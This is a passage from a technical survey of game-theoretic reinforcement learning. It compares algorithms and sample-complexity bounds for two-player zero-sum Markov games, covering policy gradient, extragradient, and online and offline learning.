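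So if no small change to x improves its payoff against y, no large change does either. The ratio in front is large when games rarely start in states that a best response would visit. A player who seldom visits a state gets almost no gradient there, even if its policy plays badly in that state. Requiring this ratio to be bounded is weaker than requiring bounded concentrability, because it concerns only best responses and not all policies. Daskalakis and colleagues give a five-state game in which their coefficient is finite but the concentrability coefficient is infinite.

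The proof uses this property for both players, to show that the fast player stays close to a best response and that a small slope of L(x) implies a small gap for the slow player. L(x) can have kinks where the best response changes, as it does at q = 1/2 in the two-room game, so the proof uses a smoothed version of L.

The final guarantee is that the average gap over all N policies the slow player uses during training is at most ε in expectation, once N is large enough. The required N grows only polynomially in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, the mismatch coefficient and the inverse of the stopping probability. If the designer draws one of the N policies at random, its expected gap is at most ε, and the chance that its gap exceeds 10ε is at most 10%. The last policy could have a gap above 10ε, because the proof bounds the slope only on average over the run. A designer who can compute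 best responses can draw several policies and keep the one with the best worst case.

### Training an opponent to measure the policy

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm also treats the players differently, but it assumes one designer controls both. It starts with an estimate V₀ = 0 and repeats two steps K times.

- **Greedy step.** Both players play the local games built from the current estimate for T' rounds, using optimistic mirror descent. The new policy x_k is the average of the max player's strategies over those rounds.
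- **Iteration step.** The designer freezes x_k and trains a new min player against it for T rounds by natural policy gradient. The payoff of x_k against this opponent is the next estimate, V_k.

In mirror descent, a player multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential factor that is larger for actions with better payoffs, and then rescales. The optimistic version applies the latest factor once more as a forecast of the next round, and drops the forecast when the real payoffs arrive. According to *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, this reduces the error of the average strategies from order 1/√T' to order 1/T'. Averaging is safe here because payoffs in a local game are linear. (One of the formulas that Zhao and colleagues print for the local game omits γ, but their sampling algorithm includes it.)

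Natural policy gradient adjusts the ordinary gradient so that step size reflects the change in action probabilities rather than in parameters. With a separate parameter for each state and action, it also multiplies probabilities by exponential factors, here based on long-run payoffs. Because x_k is frozen, training the opponent is an ordinary single-player learning problem. The trained opponent may not be a perfect best response, so V_k may be higher than the true worst-case value of x_k.

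With exact gradients, Theorem 1 bounds the gap of the final policy x_K, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

C₁/((1−γ)⁴T) + C₂ log T'/((1−γ)⁴T') + C₃γ^K/(1−γ).

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are concentrability coefficients. The term with T is the error from stopping the opponent's training early, and the term with T' is the error from solving the local games only approximately. The last term is the remaining error from the initial estimate. Two of the four factors of 1/(1−γ) come from errors accumulating over iterations and rounds of play, and the other two come from the subroutines. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the fourth power is higher than necessary.

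At γ = 0.9, if all coefficients and hidden constants were 1, K = 66 would reduce the last term to 0.01, but reducing the first term to the same size would require a million updates of the opponent in each iteration. Theorem 2 speeds up the opponent's training by adding a small bonus for randomness to its reward. The training error then shrinks by a factor of γ with each update, but the bonus introduces a bias of up to τ log|A|/(1−γ), where τ is the size of the bonus and |A| is the number of actions. The local games still need about as many rounds as before.

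For large games, Zhao and colleagues replace the table with a formula that computes action probabilities from features of the state, and they estimate every gradient from sampled play. After T updates with N samples each, the error is on the order of 1/√T + 1/N^(1/4), plus a representation error that more samples don't remove, because the formula cannot represent every policy. Reducing the first two terms to ε takes about ε⁻² updates with ε⁻⁴ samples each, or ε⁻⁶ samples in total.

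Zhao and colleagues compare this with ε^−12.5 for the method of Daskalakis and colleagues. Halving ε would multiply the number of samples by 64 under the first bound and by about 5,800 under the second. The comparison is between proven bounds and may not reflect how the algorithms perform. Daskalakis and colleagues claim only a "polynomial" bound and say they did not try to optimise the exponent. They also solve a harder problem, since their players cannot see each other's actions or train against a fixed opponent. *A Natural Actor-Critic Framework for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) addresses an intermediate case, in which the players don't see each other's actions but have to agree in advance on an "etiquette" for the two training stages.

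### Damping the cycle: extragradient and the ratio game

When both players learn at the same speed, they cycle because each reacts to the other's old policy. The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and uses them to move from the original point. The optimistic gradient method needs half as many measurements because it reuses slopes from the previous round. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023) describes both methods. In the two-room game with η = 0.15, extragradient shrinks the squared distance from equilibrium by about 1% per round near the equilibrium, whereas plain gradient play increases it by 1%.

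For matrix games this solves the problem. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proves that the error of the players' latest strategies falls at least as fast as 1/√T, for a class of problems that includes all matrix games. This is called last-iterate convergence because the guarantee applies to the final policies, not to an average or a random draw.

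Whether extragradient always works in Markov games is unclear even when there is only one state. In von Neumann's ratio game, the action pair (a,b) pays R(a,b) and ends the game with probability S(a,b), which is always at least some ζ > 0. The expected total is the expected reward per round divided by the chance of stopping per round:

V(x,y) = Σ x(a)R(a,b)y(b) / Σ x(a)S(a,b)y(b).

The two-room game is a ratio game in which R is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, and S is 1 for a match and 0.1 for a miss.

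Proofs that extragradient converges usually rely on the Minty condition, which requires that the players' combined direction of movement never points away from the equilibrium. In the two-room game, this direction is always perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, which the condition allows. Daskalakis and colleagues construct ratio games that violate the condition. In the following example of their construction, the max player picks the row.

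| | Column 1 (stops with probability 0.1) | Column 2 (always stops) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Row 2 is always better for the max player, and column 2 is the best reply to it, so the equilibrium is row 2 and column 2. If the players start at row 1 and column 1, the payoff is −10. The max player moves towards the equilibrium along a slope of 11, but a slope of 99 holds the min player at column 1. The combined direction therefore points away from the equilibrium. Once the probability of row 1 drops below about 0.09, the min player's slope reverses and moves that player towards column 2. The players can still reach the equilibrium, but a proof cannot assume that they get closer to it at every step.

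Daskalakis and colleagues found in experiments that extragradient converged in a game of this form. It also converged, more slowly and with oscillations, in a randomly generated ratio game where the condition fails even close to the equilibrium. In 2020 they asked whether extragradient with a constant learning rate has last-iterate convergence in every ratio game with a fixed ζ.

Later research has weakened the Minty condition by letting the direction point away from the equilibrium to a limited extent. *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) tested several variants of extragradient on a ratio game and found that they converged well, although the allowance needed was more than ten times the estimated rate at which the slopes can change. *Solving Stochastic Variational Inequalities without the Bounded Variance Assumption* (2026) still counts this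 condition among the weakest used to bound the running time for such problems. Nobody appears to have published a proof that covers every ratio game.

Daskalakis and colleagues asked the question because they wanted a rule that both players could follow without first agreeing on who learns slowly. Other algorithms now provide such a rule, so the question remains open only for extragradient and its close relatives.

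### Symmetric methods that work in Markov games

*Faster Last-iterate Convergence* damps the cycles with an entropy bonus, which rewards both players for randomising. In every round, each player's policy in state s changes according to

new x(a|s) ∝ old x(a|s)^(1−ητ) × exp(η × payoff of a in the local game).

The exponent 1−ητ pulls the probabilities towards equality, and each player calculates the payoffs using a forecast of the opponent's next policy. The estimates of future value change more slowly. Each moves a fraction ητ of the way towards the current payoff of the local game, including the bonuses, which prevents the local games from changing faster than the players can learn them.

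For a fixed τ, the policies converge exponentially fast to the equilibrium of the game with bonuses. Choosing τ in proportion to the target gap ε keeps the bias from the bonuses small. With S states, the latest pair of policies has a duality gap of at most ε after about S/((1−γ)⁵ε) rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof allows only tiny steps, with η at most (1−γ)³/(32,000 S). At that step size, halving the guaranteed error in the two-room game with ε = 0.1 takes about half a trillion rounds, while value iteration solves the game in a few rounds. The paper's comparison also lists a better bound, 1/((1−γ)³ε), for methods that solve the local games almost completely before each update of the estimates. The new method's advantage is that both players follow one simple loop, but they need full information about their payoffs and must tell each other the entropy of their policies.

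#### Learning from one's own payoffs

In two methods from 2026, each player sees only the state and its own actions and payoffs, and play continues along a single path without restarts.

In October 2026, Zhang gave an algorithm whose duality gap after t rounds is at most about

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1−γ)^(9/4) (t + 1)^(1/4)),

where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. With high probability, this holds in all rounds at once and from every starting state. The best earlier guarantee for all rounds, by Cai and colleagues, fell only slightly more slowly than t^(−1/9). Halving the gap bound therefore takes 16 times as many rounds instead of more than 500 times as many.

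In every round, each player adjusts its policy for the current state using the observed payoff divided by the probability of the action it took, which compensates for rarely chosen actions. A penalty based on the logarithms of the action probabilities keeps them away from zero. A moving average that updates quickly tracks the payoff at each state. The algorithm keeps its value estimates fixed until play has visited every state, then moves them a small, capped distance towards these averages and weakens the penalty. The penalty weakens more slowly while the estimates are still far from the averages.

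L is an upper limit on the expected time to get from any state to any other, and it must hold for every pair of policies, which is a strong requirement. A two-room game that restarts whenever the seeker finds the hider does not meet it, because a seeker who always searches room 1 never finds a hider who is always in room 2. If the seeker also gives up with probability 0.1 after each miss, the requirement holds with L = 10. Even then, with all hidden factors set to 1, Zhang's bound drops below 10, the largest possible payoff, only after about 280 million rounds.

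*Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes only that at least one pair of policies visits every state and settles into a stable pattern in finite time. The restarting two-room game meets this condition because two players who choose their actions by coin toss form such a pair. The usual entropy bonus can make the probabilities of poor actions exponentially small, so that play practically stops visiting some states. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour instead use Tsallis entropy, a bonus based on the square roots of the probabilities, which keeps those probabilities much larger.

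The bound guarantees an expected duality gap of at most ε for the final policies after on the order of ε⁻⁸⁰ samples, which is 10⁸⁰ at ε = 0.1. The result shows that a polynomial number of samples is enough under the weaker condition, but it gives no useful estimate of how long training would take. Setting the learning rates also requires knowing properties of the game that players rarely know.

#### The price of convergence during play

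Zhang's exponent of 1/4 cannot be improved in general. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound for matrix games, which are Markov games with one state. The bound applies when the players don't see each other's actions and must both bring the policies they actually play close to equilibrium.

Suppose one player has to distinguish two games whose payoffs differ by e. In the example, the opponent's optimal strategy makes both of the player's actions equally good in either game, so the player learns nothing when the opponent plays optimally. If the opponent is off by δ, one round gives evidence proportional to (δe)². When both players' gaps must be about f, δ and e are both of order f, so T rounds give evidence of order Tf⁴. This is enough to distinguish the games only if f is at least of order T^(−1/4). The precise theorem concerns the root-mean-square gap.

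If the players only have to output good policies at the end, they can keep exploring, δ can stay large, and the error can fall like T^(−1/2). They can also reach this faster rate if they see each other's actions. Requiring good play throughout training therefore slows learning, and a designer who wants one finished policy doesn't need to require it.

### Choosing a method

The table shows only the dependence on ε. For the symmetric methods, ε bounds the duality gap, which is a stronger guarantee than a one-sided gap of ε.

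| Method | Main requirements | Policies with a guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | episodes that end; agreement on who learns slowly | slow player's, drawn at random | ε^−12.5 samples, according to Zhao and colleagues |
| Zhao and colleagues | control of both players; restarts; low concentrability | max player's final policy, up to representation error | ε⁻⁶ samples |
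| *Faster Last-iterate Convergence* | full information; shared entropies | both players' latest | 1/ε rounds, without sampling |
| Ouhamma and Kamgarpour | one pair of policies that visits every state | both players' final, on average | ε⁻⁸⁰ samples |
| Zhang | every pair of policies visits every state | both players', in every round | ε⁻⁴ rounds |

If the rules are known and the game is small, these methods are unnecessary. Value iteration with linear programming is faster, and two best-response calculations can certify the result.

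An asymmetric method suits a designer who needs one policy and controls both sides during training, as with the pursuit drone. The slow player's losses during training don't matter, and the trained opponent gives a first indication of the policy's worst case. Among the methods in the table, only Zhao and colleagues' method has a theorem for games too large to store a separate entry for each state. Zhang's algorithm has a lower exponent, but it isn't the better choice for such games because it has to store an entry for every state and visit each state repeatedly.

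A symmetric method is better when the players are separate parties or when they use their policies while learning. Rivals have no reason to agree on who should learn slowly, since a faster opponent can exploit the slow player during learning. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence* gives this as one reason for treating both players alike. Last-iterate convergence also helps when the policy is a neural network because, as Fiegel and colleagues point out, it isn't clear how to average several networks into one policy.

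With Zhang's method, the learner's payoff also approaches that of a best response against any opponent whose policy converges, even one running a different algorithm. The learner can therefore exploit a weak opponent, which an optimal fixed policy may not do.

An ordinary training run with any of these methods may be far too short for the theoretical bound to be informative, so the designer should freeze the finished policy and compute or train a new best response to it.

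## How much data a given gap requires

The sampling methods in the table above need at least on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples, where one sample is one observed transition. Methods designed to use less data need only on the order of ε⁻². No method can do better in general, because the average of N random observations typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√N. The number of samples also depends on the number of states S, the players' numbers of actions A and B, the discount factor, and how much control the learner has over the data. A learner with a simulator can query any state and pair of actions, a learner playing online has to reach a state before observing anything there, and a learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect new data. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors unless shown.

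### Estimating the game with a simulator

The plug-in method estimates the game, solves the estimated game and uses the resulting policy. Zhang and colleagues analyse it for a learner who knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. The learner queries the simulator N times for each of the SAB combinations of a state and two actions, and uses the observed frequencies of the next states to estimate the transition probabilities.

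The error in the value is easy to bound. For each combination, compare the average of V* over the N sampled next states with its true mean. V* lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of these averages is wrong by more than

1/(1−γ) × √(2 ln(2SAB/δ) / N).

The estimated game's Shapley operator therefore moves V* by at most γ times this amount. By the stopping rule for value iteration, the value of the estimated game is then within

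γ/(1−γ)² × √(2 ln(2SAB/δ) / N)

of V*. In the two-room game, SAB = 8. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, an error of at most 0.1 requires about 9.3 million queries per combination, or 75 million in total. One query per combination would actually be enough, because chance plays no part in this game's transitions, but the bound also has to cover games where it does.

In this bound N grows as 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²). Zhang and colleagues reduce the fourth power to a third by tracking variances. The value of the next state can vary by as much as 1/(1−γ) in one round, but not in every round, because the discounted total also lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The variance of that total is at most of order 1/(1−γ)², spread over roughly 1/(1−γ) rounds. For ε up to 1/√(1−γ), estimating the value to within ε therefore takes about SAB/((1−γ)³ε²) samples.

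### Why a good policy takes more data than a good value

If a policy x solves local games whose entries are wrong by up to e, the earlier bound for errors in the estimates shows that x can have a gap of 2e/(1−γ). Guaranteeing a gap of ε therefore requires e to be at most (1−γ)ε/2. At γ = 0.9, this takes 400 times as many samples as estimating the payoffs to within ε. The total number of samples rises to SAB/((1−γ)⁵ε²).

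A different argument can avoid the extra factor. Let V̂ be the value of the estimated game and L̂(x) the worst-case value of x there. If x is optimal in the estimated game, the two are equal, so

gap of x = (V* − V̂) + (L̂(x) − L(x)).

The first bracket is the error in the value. The second would be just as small if the planner had fixed x before sampling. But the planner chose x using the same samples, and may have chosen it because sampling errors made it look better than it is.

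Zhang and colleagues get around this dependence one state at a time. They replace a state s in the estimated game with an absorbing state worth a fixed amount u, so the solution no longer depends on the samples from s. With the right u, the values of the other states don't change. The right u is unknown, so the proof considers a fine grid of candidates. The proof also needs a smooth planner, meaning one whose policy changes only slightly when the estimated payoffs change slightly. An ordinary linear program may switch policies abruptly at a near-tie, but a small entropy bonus in each local game prevents this.

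With a smooth planner, SAB/((1−γ)³ε²) samples are enough for an ε-equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether that many samples are enough with every planner. Their proof bounds each player's gap separately using the same samples, so a designer who needs only the max player's policy saves no data with this method.

### Lower bounds and the number of action pairs

Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner who knows the rewards while sampling needs at least on the order of S(A+B)/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, whether the goal is an ε-equilibrium or only the value. If the learner sees the rewards only after sampling, the lower bound rises to SAB/((1−γ)³ε²), because the rewards could make any of the AB action pairs decisive. The plug-in method matches this higher bound. It can also reuse the same samples for M reward functions, which increases the number of samples needed by only a factor of log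 M.

The amount of data required grows with the opponent's number of actions, even when the goal is a policy for only one player. Suppose that in a one-round game, the max player chooses one of two rows and the opponent chooses one of B columns. Row 2 always pays 1/2. Row 1 pays 1/2 + ε on average, except that one column may be a trap where it pays 1/2 − ε. For a gap below ε/2, the max player has to choose row 1 more than half the time if there is no trap, and less than half the time if there is one. The learner therefore has to check every column for the trap, which takes about B/ε² samples if it sees only noisy payoffs.

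When players alternate moves, only one acts in each state, so there are no action pairs. Sidford and colleagues solve such games with SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples for ε below 1, where A is the number of actions in each state. This matches the lower bound for a Markov decision process, so an opponent adds essentially nothing to the data required.

### Carrying over results for games of fixed length

Most later results concern games that last exactly H rounds, without discounting. To apply them to a discounted game, cut it off after H rounds and multiply the reward in each round by its discount. The missing rewards are worth at most γ^H/(1−γ). Cutting them off lowers the value of the game by at most this much, and since no reward is negative, x guarantees at least as much in the full game as in the shortened one. Hence

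gap of x in the full game ≤ gap of x in the shortened game + γ^H/(1−γ).

The same inequality holds for the duality gap. Since γ^H ≤ e^(−(1−γ)H), the last term is at most ε/2 when

H ≥ ln(2/((1−γ)ε)) / (1−γ).

A gap of ε/2 in the shortened game then gives a gap of ε in the full one. At ε = 0.1, H is 53 for γ = 0.9 and about 760 for γ = 0.99.

The resulting policy usually depends on the round, so its worst case must include opponents whose play also depends on the round. Using its first-round rule in every round gives a stationary policy. If the original policy has a gap of at most ε from every state, this rule has a local loss of at most ε, but the stationary policy's gap can be as large as ε/(1−γ).

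*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) gives an algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium of a fixed-length game with H⁴S(A+B)/ε² simulator samples. The learner samples each player's actions one at a time and draws the other player's action from that player's current policy, so the count depends on A+B instead of AB. The bound is optimal for fixed-length games, where the transition probabilities may differ in every round and the learner must estimate them separately for each round. In a discounted game the probabilities are the same in every round, so H⁴ has one more factor of H than necessary. The plug-in method has the right power of 1/(1−γ) but depends on AB, so neither method attains the discounted lower bound for known rewards.

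### Online play

Even an online learner who controls both players can reach a state only by choosing actions that lead there. The usual remedy is optimism, which means adding a bonus to the estimated payoff of rarely tried actions and shrinking it as observations accumulate. If the learner overestimates an action, trying it provides data that corrects the estimate.

*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) compares the main methods for fixed-length games, using ε as a bound on the duality gap. V-learning needs H⁶S(A+B)/ε² samples, but its final policies depend on the history of play. Nash-VI, an earlier method, needs H⁴SAB/ε² samples and returns policies that depend only on the state and round. The paper's own algorithm matches Nash-VI's sample count but stores only about SABH numbers, whereas Nash-VI stores an estimate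 of every transition probability, or about S²ABH numbers. A single-player lower bound of H⁴SA/ε² also applies to games, so both algorithms depend optimally on S and H but may not depend optimally on the number of actions.

These counts hold only once the number of samples reaches a threshold, which is S³ABH⁴ for Nash-VI and SABH¹⁰ for the new algorithm. Substituting these thresholds into the common bound shows that it applies for ε up to about 1/S for Nash-VI and 1/H³ for the new algorithm. With 100 states and H = 53, these limits are 0.01 and 0.000007, so the new algorithm has the weaker guarantee here. Its threshold is lower only in games with more than H³ states.

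Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, study a simpler way to explore. Before each episode, the learner draws a game at random from those that fit the observations, weighted by their current probability, and plays an equilibrium policy of that game. Over K episodes, the learner's expected total falls short of K times the value of the game by at most

37HS √(ABHK ln(SABHK)).

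The average shortfall per episode therefore tends to zero, whatever learning rule the opponent uses. The expectation is over games drawn from the learner's initial beliefs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this rate for every individual game.

This shortfall, called regret, does not bound the gap, because the opponent in the theorem learns only from past play and may never find the best response to the learner's policy.

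### Why records of equilibrium play are not enough

In a Markov decision process, a fixed dataset that covers an optimal policy is enough to learn a good one. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show that a dataset that covers a Nash equilibrium is not enough in zero-sum games. Their example is a one-round game in which one payoff is either 0 or 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
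|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

If the unknown payoff is 0, the equilibrium is row 1 and column 1, and the value is 0.25. If it is 1, the equilibrium is row 2 and column 2, and the value is 0.75. A dataset containing the other three action pairs in equal shares includes equilibrium play for both versions of the game, but no amount of such data distinguishes them.

The max player's best compromise is to toss a fair coin, which has a gap of 0.125 in both versions. Any other mixture has a larger gap in one of them. The min player faces the same problem, so Cui and Du find that no method can guarantee a duality gap below 0.25.

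The worst-case value of row 2 depends on what happens when the min player replies with column 1, but an equilibrium opponent in the second version never plays that column. Equilibrium data are sufficient in the two-room game only because both players choose by tossing coins, so every combination gets tried. In the house with a staircase, a dataset in which every hider stays upstairs contains no information about the cellar, where the seeker may be weakest.

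### Unilateral coverage and pessimism

Cui and Du's condition for learning both policies is unilateral coverage. For some equilibrium (x*, y*), the dataset must cover x* paired with every min-player policy and y* paired with every max-player policy. A dataset covers a pair of policies if every combination of state and actions that can occur under that pair has a positive probability of appearing in the data. The two-version game shows that learning can be impossible when the dataset is missing just one required combination.

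Their algorithm works backwards from the last round. For the max player, it replaces each payoff in the local games with a deliberately low estimate:

reward + estimated average of v over next states − 4H √(ln(HSAB/δ) / n(s,a,b)),

or 0 if the result is negative. Here v is the low estimate for the next round, and n(s,a,b) counts how often the data for this round contain the combination (or is 1 if they never do). The algorithm solves the resulting matrix games and keeps the max player's half of the solution as x. A separate calculation with high estimates gives the min player's policy y.

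This is pessimism, the opposite of the optimism used in online learning. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot test whether a rarely observed action is worse than it looks, and if it overestimates the action, an opponent playing a best response would exploit the mistake.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the low estimates are below the true payoffs. Then v ≤ L(x), so the algorithm also returns v as a lower bound on the worst-case value of its policy. The high estimates give an upper bound on U(y), and the difference between the two bounds the duality gap from above without further play.

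In the two-version game, a pessimistic max player assumes the missing entry is 0, chooses row 1, and correctly expects to receive at least 0.25. A pessimistic min player assumes the entry is 1, chooses column 2, and correctly expects to concede at most 0.75. Each player's policy is optimal in one version and has a gap of 0.5 in the other.

### How much data one policy needs

Cui and Du state their theorem for the duality gap, but their proof bounds each player's gap separately. For the max player, the main step is

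V* − L(x) ≤ V^{x*,y'} − v ≤ 2 × (expected sum of the deductions when x* plays y'),

where y' is the min player's half of the solution to the pessimistic games. The first inequality holds because v ≤ L(x) and x* earns at least V* against any opponent. The second holds because x does at least as well as x* against y' in the pessimistic games, and each deduction can cause an error of at most twice its own size.

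The right-hand side involves only play by x*, so the max player's gap needs only the first half of unilateral coverage, x* against every opponent. The data need not show how y* fares against other policies. The two-version game is consistent with this. When the unknown payoff is 0, the dataset contains both replies to row 1, the optimal row, and pessimism finds that row. When the payoff is 1, the dataset lacks one reply to row 2, and pessimism fails for the max player even though the data cover everything the min player needs.

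For the one-sided goal, a designer can thus use records of one strong player facing many different opponents. This can greatly reduce the amount of data needed when the max player has more actions than the min player. Let C_x be the largest ratio between how often a combination occurs when x* faces some opponent and how often it occurs in the data. Because the opponent could always choose the same one of its B actions, C_x is at least B. In a one-round game, it equals B if the data come from x* playing against uniformly random actions. The corresponding coefficient for the min player is at least A. With A = 10 and B = 2, the max player's coefficient can be as low as 2, while the coefficient for a guarantee covering both players is at least 10. However, the designer usually doesn't know x* when collecting the data.

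Cui and Du's best bound on the duality gap from n episodes is √(C*SABH³/n), where C* is the larger of the two players' coefficients. The factor AB comes from summing errors over all action pairs. We can reduce this factor for a single player by replacing y' in their argument with a policy that, in each state, picks the one column that is worst for x* in the pessimistic game. The chain of inequalities still holds, but play now involves only A action pairs in each state, so the sum has SA terms per round instead of SAB. The min player's sum has SB terms.

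For discounted games, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* proves that

C S(A+B) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

independent transitions are enough for a duality gap of order ε, for every ε up to 1/(1−γ). A lower bound on the duality gap matches this up to logarithmic factors when ε is not too large. (The inequality printed in the theorem is true of every pair of policies because its signs are reversed, but the proof bounds both players' gaps.) The algorithm computes the two policies separately, so a designer can run only the max player's half.

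C is the "clipped" coefficient, which caps each frequency at 1/(S(A+B)) before dividing by the frequency in the data. If the data are spread evenly over all SAB combinations, C is at most AB/(A+B), and the bound becomes SAB/((1−γ)³ε²), the same as for the plug-in method. So A+B samples per state are not always enough, even though the formula has A+B in place of AB. The saving depends on whether the data concentrate on the combinations that matter.

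### The bounds in numbers

The table applies these formulas to a game with S = 100, A = B = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and sets all omitted factors to 1. The rows with H use 53 rounds and a target of ε/2 in the shortened game.

| Data and method | Formula | Samples | What ε bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, lower bound with known rewards | S(A+B)/((1−γ)³ε²) | 2 × 10⁸ | each player's gain from deviating |
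| Simulator, plug-in with a smooth planner | SAB/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10⁹ | each player's gain from deviating |
| Simulator, plug-in with any planner | SAB/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 10¹¹ | each player's gain from deviating |
| Simulator, fixed-length method | H⁴S(A+B)/(ε/2)² | 6 × 10¹² | each player's gain from deviating |
| Online play, Nash-VI | H⁴SAB/(ε/2)² | 3 × 10¹³ | duality gap |
| Fixed data, spread evenly (C = 5) | C S(A+B)/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10⁹ | duality gap |

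The online figure is optimistic, because at this ε Nash-VI has not reached the threshold where its formula applies. The fixed-length figures are high mainly because the conversion makes H 5.3 times 1/(1−γ), and raising that factor to the fourth power multiplies the count by almost 800. The formulas also allow for rewards of up to 1 in every round, although discounting reduces the maximum to less than 0.005 after 53 rounds. A method analysed directly for discounting is therefore a better choice for a designer with a simulator and a discounted game.

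All these sample counts grow at least in proportion to the number of states. For Go, which Li, Jiao and colleagues name as a game with suitable dimensions for their algorithm, the bound exceeds 10¹⁰⁸ samples at their own figure of 2³⁶¹ states. Large games need methods that generalise between states. Li and colleagues' 2026 work on robust decision processes keeps the ε⁻² rate for zero-sum Markov games with continuous states, but only up to the error of the formula that approximates the value.
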